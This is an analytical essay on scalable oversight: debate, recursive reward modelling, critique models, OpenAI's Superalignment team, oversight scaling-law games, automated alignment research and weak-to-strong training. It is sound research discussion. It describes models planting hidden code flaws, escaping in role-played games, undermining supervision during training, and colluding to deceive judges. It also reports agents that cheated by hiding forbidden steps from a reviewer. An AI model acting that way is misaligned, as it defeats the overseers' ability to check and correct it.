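In debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, one model argues that the codebase is sound and another argues that it isn't. The critic might begin by claiming that the billing module can charge a customer twice. The defender replies that a lock prevents this. The critic then points to a line that releases the lock too early. The rater only has to decide whether that line does what the critic claims, without reading the whole codebase. Training rewards whichever model wins, so each learns to attack the weakest point in the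 other's case. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because the critic needs to find only one faulty step in the defender's argument.

Recursive reward modelling comes from Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. Leike later took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, and his *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) explained the method with much the same example. At level one, raters judge things they can check unaided, such as whether a reported bug is real, and developers use ordinary RLHF to train a bug-finding assistant on those judgements. At level two, a rater uses that assistant to judge a whole codebase, and developers use the assisted ratings to train the model that writes code. But proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test case, which could have its own bugs. Judging the test case is then a level-two task, so the assistant that writes it has to learn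 from assisted ratings, and judging the codebase becomes a level-three task.

All this depends on knowing when to trust the assistant, which Leike didn't know how to determine. Above level one, the assistant does work that nobody can check directly. It might also be better than its developers at recognising a task's level. If a model detects a level-four task during level-three training, it has identified a task on which nobody can check its work.

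The codebase example makes the three methods look more alike than they are. Amplification in its usual form trains a model to imitate the verdicts of a person with helpers, while recursive reward modelling trains it to produce work that such a team rates highly. Recursive reward modelling depends on work being easier to judge than to do, which is no benefit to imitation.

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, offers a way to describe what the extra help could achieve. In an appendix, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, treat a person as a computer with limited time and a model as one with unlimited power. Let $V$ be the person's check, which equals 1 if the person accepts the answer $y$ to question $x$. Ordinary RLHF can then handle problems of the form

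$$\exists y:\; V(x,y)=1$$

meaning that some answer passes the check. Adding a critic gives

$$\exists y\;\forall c:\; V(x,y,c)=1$$

so the answer must survive every possible critique $c$. Each further round of replies adds another "there exists" or "for all" and reaches problems that are believed to be harder. Debate with enough rounds reaches every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

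This is only an analogy, because the formula requires the answer to survive every critique, and a real critic finds only some of them. A broken codebase would therefore pass if the critic couldn't find the bug.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's three-part plan: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research.

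In its 2022 plan, OpenAI wrote that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it relies on people being able to accurately evaluate what AI systems do. OpenAI thought people were still fairly good at this, but expected that to change once models took on work such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. It warned that models might then learn to tell raters what the raters wanted to hear. It didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

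But the same document calls RLHF a core building block of the proposals that OpenAI was most excited about, and therefore worth perfecting. It uses "fundamental" more loosely than the 2023 survey does, because OpenAI intended to overcome the limitation by giving raters AI assistants and then running RLHF on the assisted ratings. This raises the survey's problem of deciding what still counts as RLHF, but the answer made no difference to what OpenAI planned to fund.

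Recursive reward modelling was the main direction for the second part of the plan, and OpenAI already had a few prototypes. One model wrote chapter summaries so raters could judge a summary of a book they hadn't read. Another browsed the web and supplied quotations with its answers so raters could check the facts. A third wrote critiques of its own summaries. OpenAI was also building a set of coding tasks that people would find very hard to evaluate without help.

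The third part of the plan explains why the help didn't have to work forever. OpenAI knew of no alignment solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. It aimed instead for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, while people spent more and more of their time reviewing the system's work. OpenAI's Superalignment team took up this goal a year later.

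OpenAI acknowledged several ways its 2022 plan could go wrong. An AI assistant with a subtle bias could spread it through everything it helped to judge. The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. OpenAI also said it was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness (the study of how systems behave in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), two of the main alternatives to better ratings.

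### Whether judging is easier than doing

If people are going to review research that AI systems produce, reviewing it has to be easier than producing it. The August plan asserted in one sentence that it is, and Leike (2022) defended the claim at length that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

He argued from several examples. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in. Shoppers can compare phones without being able to build one. Companies put far less effort into judging employees' work than the employees put into doing it.

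Leike's closest example to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours. Four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which he called incredibly high.

The 77% agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. The conference rejects most submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter of them would agree on 62.5%, mostly by rejecting the same papers. On that assumption, 77% is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so the reviews clearly contain some signal. But two committees can agree and both be wrong if they share a blind spot, and AI systems trained to please reviewers would learn to exploit such blind spots.

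Leike's essay also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. Telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is much harder than encrypting the picture. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check what is in them without laboratory equipment, so the market is full of poor products.

Two of his caveats apply directly to the codebase. The first is that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to judge than honest work. He describes a malicious system that plants a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the code. The second is that judging gets harder when it isn't safe to run the code. In that case, he concedes, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in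 it.

Leike defended the claim that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce. If it weren't, he argued, purely human research would be in trouble too, because somebody who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else that the solution worked. This is a fair point about honest researchers, but it supports the plan less than it seems to. Human researchers rarely try to deceive their colleagues, whereas the plan has to work even when nobody knows whether the AI system is trying to deceive the people judging its work.

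Researchers developing debate, including Christiano, had already reported a problem of this kind in 2020, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The opponent can refute this by naming a number that divides it, but finding one may be practically impossible, even though quick statistical tests can show that the number isn't prime. The equivalent for the codebase is a long argument that the program is safe, with an error that neither side can find. Leike replied that an assistant could explain the statistical test to the rater, who could accept it as evidence.

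He took more seriously the possibility that a model could learn something it can't explain. His example, taken from earlier work, is a system that predicts very accurately how a drug will affect the body but can't say why. Raters then can't tell whether a drug it designs has harmful effects that appear only years later. For code, his answer was that the assistant would point out the missing evidence and the developers would throw the code away, even if it was correct. This is safe, but it could leave developers with slower programs or force them to do the work themselves. He thought a large burden of this kind might be acceptable for alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market.

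### An experiment on the problem and the remedy

When Leike wrote, the best evidence about AI help for raters came from his own team. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise what a passage said about a topic and to write critiques of such summaries. They collected more than 6,000 questions on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and articles. They trained the models on examples written by people, without reinforcement learning.

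In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find, with no time limit. Half of them worked alone. The other half also saw eight critiques by the best model, sorted by how helpful it predicted they would be, and could adopt or edit any of them. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some with a flaw that the writer deliberately made hard to spot.

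Contractors with AI help found about 50% more flaws and took barely any longer. The extra flaws were mostly minor, but some were major or critical. The higher count alone is weak evidence, because a contractor who sees eight complaints might accept a few invalid ones. The misleading summaries helped settle this, because their writers knew which flaws they had planted and could check the contractors' lists.

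| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their writers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries in which contractors found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

With the help, contractors found two-thirds more planted flaws, though the paper's summary gives the increase as 50%. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the increase is probably real but its size is uncertain. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that contractors weren't simply accepting the model's suggestions.

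The experiment served as evidence for both the problem and the remedy. The 2023 survey cited it for the claim that raters missed more than half of critical errors. Contractors missed 73% of the planted flaws when working alone and still missed 55% with help.

But this is weak evidence for a limit on human intelligence. The task was not hard, since it took around ten minutes or less, the contractors could read the passage, and the researchers told them to read only as much as they needed. Leike suggested that the help may have worked so well because the contractors weren't very careful. If so, the missed flaws are among the simple mistakes that the survey calls tractable, and better-paid contractors or a second rater might have caught many of them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that an easy task leaves little room for help to make a difference, and that the result might not carry over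 to harder tasks.

The paper's less famous experiments had weaker results. Because RLHF mostly learns from comparisons, the researchers first tested whether critiques helped contractors choose between two summaries, using the combined judgement of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people improved accuracy. Critiques written by the model produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers dropped this approach because it needed too much labelling. The well-known 50% figure therefore measures help with listing flaws, which is only indirectly related to the data RLHF uses. The researchers also did not train a summarising model on the assisted judgements to see whether it improved.

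They also tested whether a simple form of debate, with one answer and one round of criticism, could tell honest summaries from misleading ones. In the debate method, the model wrote critiques of a summary and estimated how helpful the best one was. They compared this with the model's direct estimate of whether the summary had flaws. Writing more critiques improved the debate method, but it never did as well as the direct estimate. The researchers concluded that simple debate would probably work less well than ordinary RLHF on this task, though they thought larger models or harder tasks might change that.

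### What models notice and don't report

A critic that improves more slowly than the model it criticises will eventually be useless. Saunders and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This was good news for the plan, although the pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the pattern was a general law, and didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

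They also asked whether models could explain every flaw they detected. They had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of which answer had flaws. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the answer with the milder critique won. If the first method picks better answers, the model can apparently detect flaws that it can't or doesn't put into words.

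On summaries, the models were better at recognizing flaws than at describing them, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Results on the artificial tasks were mixed, perhaps because each critique there could be reliably checked, which favored the method that relied on critiques. The summary result is more worrying for the plan, because a rater can act only on flaws that the assistant describes. Leike called the gap surprisingly small and reported that his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of the problem, even on a set of code made for the purpose. But he was worried that the gap didn't shrink in larger models.

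### From planted bugs to debates

When a task is too hard for people to judge, researchers can't easily tell whether AI help improved the judgements. Leike recommended a solution, which he credited to William Saunders, that generalises the planted flaws. Researchers take a real answer, introduce a subtle error, and randomly show raters either the original or the altered version, with or without help. Since the researchers know where the error is, they can count how often raters find it. However, an assistant might learn to recognise the signs of tampering instead of the error itself, especially if the same model planted the error.

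Another approach, called sandwiching, uses people who know less than the model, while experts who know more check the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested it with a very simple form of help. People answered hard questions after chatting with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. So an unreliable assistant can still be useful, at least when it isn't deceptive. But sandwiching requires experts who can check the results, and the worry about RLHF concerns tasks that even experts can't check.

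OpenAI returned to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them, which gave the researchers known errors to train and test on. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and the model also caught more bugs. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. In two years, OpenAI's models had gone from helping people find flaws to finding more than people did, and people now mainly helped by rejecting bad suggestions.

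Debate had a weaker start. People played the debaters in most of the early experiments on realistic tasks, and Saunders and colleagues described the results as generally mixed. Results were better with language models as debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%.

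These judges couldn't see the text, which is different from being unable to understand it. A debater could quote the passage that settled the question. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, with models as judges, and found that debate beat answering directly when the debaters had information that the judge didn't. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. Debate had therefore succeeded most clearly on a problem close to partial observability, which the survey had already labelled tractable. It was still unclear whether debate would help raters judge work they can't understand.

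### Whether the help has kept pace

AI help has improved along with models, but the evidence doesn't show that it keeps up with them in general, and code is one of the places where it seems to lag. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most direct attempt to measure this. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Models of varying ability took each side, and the researchers gave every model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

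$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's. A player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time.

They then compared skill in each game with general ability. In their model, general ability has no effect until a player is good enough to play at all, then raises skill linearly until the player has mastered the game. The slopes of the two sides' lines show whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve. The last column below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the supervised system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

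| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve and debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Attackers improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
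| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve and the escaping AI barely changes | 9.4% |

Debate performs best by a wide margin, although a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in a single debate. The judges' accuracy rose with their ability on three of the four question sets, and more capable debaters weren't better at misleading them. The setup assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

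The code game is the closest to the codebase example, and its result looks bad for recursive reward modelling. But more capable attackers were just more likely to produce a flaw that worked. They did not hide their flaws better, and overseers were no worse at catching the working ones. Even the strongest attackers rarely did much better than 50% against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure must come from extending the fitted lines beyond the games the models played. On the other hand, the programs were short and many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person, whereas real attacks can be spread over many files.

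The exact numbers from all four games may be unreliable. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, so it partly reflects how pleasing a model is. The best models of late 2026 are also far more capable than players such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the lines for code kept their slopes, detection has fallen further behind since then, but we can't tell from these games whether they did.

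Engels and colleagues also analysed what happens when each overseen model becomes the overseer of a stronger one, much as in the levels of recursive reward modelling. Every step has to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and that an overseer starts $b$ points ahead of an equally capable opponent. The chance of bridging a 400-point gap in $n$ equal steps is then

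$$p(n) = \left(1+10^{(400/n\,-\,b)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

When overseers have no head start, one step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 6% and four steps 2%. Smaller steps make each check easier, but not by enough to make up for having more of them. With a head start of 400 points, the success rates are 50%, 58% and 52%, so one intermediate overseer helps and three help less. Adding levels can therefore improve oversight somewhat when overseers already have an advantage, but it can't make up for the lack of one.

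Leike never expected recursive reward modelling to scale indefinitely. He thought it only had to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, much of which consists of writing and checking code. In the code game, overseers began with an advantage, but attackers improved faster than they did as general ability increased.

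## OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to carry out its plan for automating alignment research, mainly because it believed RLHF would not be enough. The team, led by Leike and by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

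### The argument and what it leaves out

OpenAI's argument had three steps:

1. Current alignment techniques, such as RLHF, rely on people being able to supervise AI.
2. People won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are.
3. So current techniques won't scale to superintelligence, and aligning it will take scientific and technical breakthroughs.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion needs two more. One is that people won't be able to judge the work of smarter systems even with good AI assistants. The other is that models won't generalise well enough from the work people can judge. RLHF has never required raters to check everything. A model trained to answer honestly when people can check might stay honest when they can't, in which case ratings on easy tasks would be enough.

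The team's programme bet on these two possibilities. OpenAI planned to train models on tasks that people struggle to evaluate by having AI systems help with the evaluation. It also planned to study and control how models generalise to tasks nobody can supervise. So OpenAI evidently thought that either approach might work, but that nobody yet knew how to make them reliable. That is a good reason to fund research on both, but it doesn't show that methods based on human ratings have to be replaced. Leike told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from that summer, that scalable oversight was a natural continuation of RLHF.

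In another interview, with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leike used buggy code to explain why generalization matters. A model trained on human ratings might learn to avoid all bugs or only those that people find, and either lesson would fit the same ratings. Leike was puzzled that so few researchers had studied which one a model learns.

A footnote to the second step lists two other assumptions that could fail. One is that models generalise favourably in use, which OpenAI therefore thought developers were already relying on. The other is that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. A model that could detect supervision could behave well only when supervised, and perfectly accurate ratings would not reveal this. This is arguably a better reason to look beyond RLHF than the one in the main text, because giving raters more help would not fix it.

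### What had changed since 2022

OpenAI now wanted breakthroughs, although eleven months earlier it had written that "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas" it could probably build systems aligned well enough to make substantial progress on alignment research.

Virtualization Review (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI's 2022 plan was about artificial general intelligence and the new one was about superintelligence. OpenAI explained that it had chosen the harder target because it was very unsure how fast AI would develop. The first step was still to build an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI's opinion of RLHF had also barely changed, since it had already said in 2022 that it didn't expect RLHF to be enough for general intelligence.

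Leike also didn't cite any new experiment in his interviews in which RLHF had failed. He repeated the announcement's argument to Wiblin, and he thought raters could still mostly judge ChatGPT's work because its tasks weren't very complex.

In fact Leike had become more optimistic. He told Filan there was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year before. He gave five reasons:

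- Language models already understood a lot about what people care about, and RLHF had worked far better on them than he expected.
- Researchers could measure progress, for example by planting flaws and counting how many people found.
- The team only had to align a system about as capable as a human researcher, which could then help with the next one.
- Judging research is easier than producing it.
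- Language models suit alignment research, because most of its tasks consist of reading and writing text.

All five appear in some form in OpenAI's plan of August 2022, so they don't explain much of the change. Moving from 60% to 85% requires evidence that is nearly four times as likely if the plan will work as if it won't. RLHF's success with chatbots is weaker evidence than that, because people who expected it to fail on superhuman systems also expected it to work on tasks that raters can judge. Leike replied that he would have become more pessimistic if researchers couldn't align even today's systems, so success had to count for something. Success does count as evidence, but only a little if both sides predicted it.

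The most relevant new evidence came from Leike's team, which had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research, including by training it further on alignment material, and found it "just not very useful". Leike thought it wasn't smart enough. Filan also mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the project a 15% chance of success within four years, though Leike's 85% estimate had no deadline.

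Leike had changed his mind about generalization. He had originally planned to avoid relying on it by checking a random sample of a system's work, so that the unchecked tasks would be of the same kind as the checked ones. Sutskever kept asking what researchers could do if they understood how models generalize. By July a group led by Collin Burns was running experiments on generalization, which led to the team's paper on weak-to-strong training that December.

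The other big change was the launch of ChatGPT. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had one group working on the company's current models and another working on problems that hadn't appeared yet. After the launch, improving RLHF became a product effort that Leike thought involved more than a hundred people on other teams, and the group working on future problems became Superalignment. RLHF's commercial success had therefore freed the alignment researchers to work on what might come after it.

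### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems by mid-2027. Working backwards from that date, Leike planned for the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished the researcher by mid-2026. A solution would have to include evidence that convinced other experts in machine learning and safety.

The team had about 20 people, and Leike expected it to stay below 100 even after four years. The computing power was a much bigger commitment. Leike said the team's 20% was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had access to or had ordered, and that it might exceed all other investments in alignment combined. He wanted methods that work better when developers use more computing power. For example, a developer can generate many critiques of an answer and keep the best, or have one model write explanations of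 every neuron in another.

The team planned to get its training signal from scalable oversight and generalization, and to check models independently with interpretability and automated searches for bad behaviour. It would not train against these checks, because a model trained to pass a check may pass it without being aligned. Leike also suggested training one model with AI-assisted ratings and another by generalization from easy tasks, then having each check the other's answers.

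The team also planned to test whether its checks could catch models it had trained to be deceptive. Each model would have a secret goal that was harmless even if achieved, such as running a Python function that does nothing.

In December 2023, OpenAI added $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on the same problems.

### The automated alignment researcher

Leike didn't picture this system as an artificial employee. He expected AI to take over one kind of task after another while people did whatever was left, until it was doing 99% or 99.9% of the work. If AI does a share $a$ of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, output can grow by a factor of at most

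$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Research can go at most 10 times faster when AI does 90% of the work, 100 times faster at 99% and 1,000 times faster at 99.9%. The tasks left to people therefore set the limit. If checking results takes a tenth of the original effort and people can't hand it over to AI, research can't go more than ten times faster, however many AI researchers are running.

Some alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment and running it. Leike expected companies to automate this anyway. The rest is research judgement, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. Experts disagreed widely about such questions, and Leike thought the team should concentrate on automating this part of the research. He told Wiblin that the team's job was to make sure people could trust AI systems once they were good enough at machine learning research,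 not to make them better at it.

Filan objected that a system able to plan, come up with new ideas and reason about misalignment might already be dangerous. Developers would then have to solve most of the alignment problem before they got any help from AI. Leike thought this depended on which abilities developed first, and that developers could find out by measuring how well models lie or copy themselves out of a company's computers. He also thought an automated researcher wouldn't need long-term goals, because it could do small tasks such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment.

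But Filan pointed out that a good suggestion for the next experiment seems to depend on the whole project. Leike proposed describing the broader goals in the prompt and training the model on whether people thought its suggestions looked promising, without waiting to see how the research turned out. This applies RLHF to research judgement, where Leike expected unaided raters to miss important mistakes, so it works only if AI assistance makes the raters good enough at catching them.

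Another worry was that the same systems would speed up AI development in general. Leike argued that if alignment and AI development benefited equally, alignment would gain proportionally more because it had fewer researchers. That would be true if each field gained the same number of automated researchers, but if automation made everyone ten times as productive, alignment would be just as far behind in relative terms.

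### The end of the team

The team lasted a little over ten months. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other members of OpenAI's board to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned after a staff revolt, but Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that Sutskever played no further part in running the team.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quoted Leike as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported on 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, within the company.

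About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Five said that the problems got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, since nobody else on the team had Sutskever's influence. Another said that the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

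One of these people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The choice mattered more because OpenAI was growing and the promise covered computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

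In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by the *New Yorker*, which found that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. If the promise allowed OpenAI to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, the company might not have broken it by May 2024. But OpenAI disbanded the team three years before the rest was due. Leike had also told Wiblin that the 20% was for work on alignment in general, and that other teams might use much of it. The team's share therefore doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI used for alignment overall, but it does show that the researchers hired to lead the effort didn't have the resources they expected.

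In a public response, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving. They emphasised close feedback and rigorous testing of models in development. By contrast, Leike had described his team's subject as "a problem that we don't have yet".

OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they wouldn't be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Leike had told Filan that working closely with other teams helped his team find out whether its methods were useful, but such contact would not have required disbanding the team.

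Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June. By August, according to Fortune (2024), Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman had also left OpenAI, so all three people who wrote the 2022 plan were gone. Their departures are weak evidence about whether the plan was sound, because the team had neither the time nor the computing power to carry it out.

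### Automated alignment research in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was running automated alignment researchers of the kind Leike had described. It tried them on weak-to-strong training in April. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. The agents could see one another's findings, but they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and an AI monitor read their code before it ran.

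Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes three-quarters of the gap, so $c_b$ is 0.75. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these values, which a low value reduces more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

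| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it has privately indicated are false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answers | 60% |
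| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost every case when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. This suggests that the agents had mostly changed the models' behaviour, not just found tricks for raising their scores. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised only one found methods that didn't generalise.

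Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. People submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, whose result may partly reflect luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the checks on general ability, so the agents faced a weak baseline. The result shows that agents can find good methods by testing many of them, but not that their first ideas are better than an expert's.

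Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmarks or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a cheating attempt, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

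Another experiment came closer to Leike's idea of using each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on tests of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 examples. However, it was optimising for the same tests used to measure the 65%, so some of the improvement may not extend beyond them.

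These results are much better than GPT-4's in 2023, when it failed to help, but they come from work where success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose this work partly because a benchmark can measure whether a fix worked, so a person doesn't have to judge it. They warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Somebody also has to notice a failure and build good tests for it before the agents can start. The original argument against RLHF concerned tasks where people can't do this reliably.

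Short experiments also help, because agents that can test 150 ideas in two days don't have to be good at choosing among them. Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But some failures may appear only when a system has been working for days. If each experiment takes weeks, researchers can try only a few ideas, and their choice matters much more.

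Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, because feedback on those abilities is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone tries it, so that researchers can save long experiments for the most promising ideas.

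## Weak-to-strong training

Besides giving raters AI help, OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped that models might learn the intended behavior from ratings that are partly wrong. In 2023 nobody could test this on models smarter overall than their raters, because none existed yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied a scaled-down version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a large language model on labels from a much smaller one and measured how far the large model outperformed the small one. The small model stood in for human raters, and the large one for a future system more capable than they are.

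The student may end up better than its teacher, even though training rewards it for giving the teacher's answers, because a large model has already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on. If it can write complicated code, it probably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for. Training on the teacher's labels then only has to get it to report this, as people want, rather than teach it to recognise good code. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion post to the paper, describes the goal as bringing out the large model's abilities as fully as training on correct answers would.

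### The setup and the score

Each experiment uses three models:

1. A small model, trained on correct answers, labels a fresh set of examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. A large model, the strong student, trains on those labels and never sees the correct answers.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling, which shows what the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

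Burns and colleagues then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. With unlimited data, ordinary training should produce such a student. Weak-to-strong training therefore works only to the extent that the student fails to match the labels it is trained on.

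The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. Initially training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as initially training the smallest.

### Better on benchmarks than on ratings

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The table shows what happened when students simply trained on the weak labels.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | The answer to a yes-or-no question, for example about ethics, science or the mood of a text | Above 20% even across very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students |
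| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 40% or more across small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

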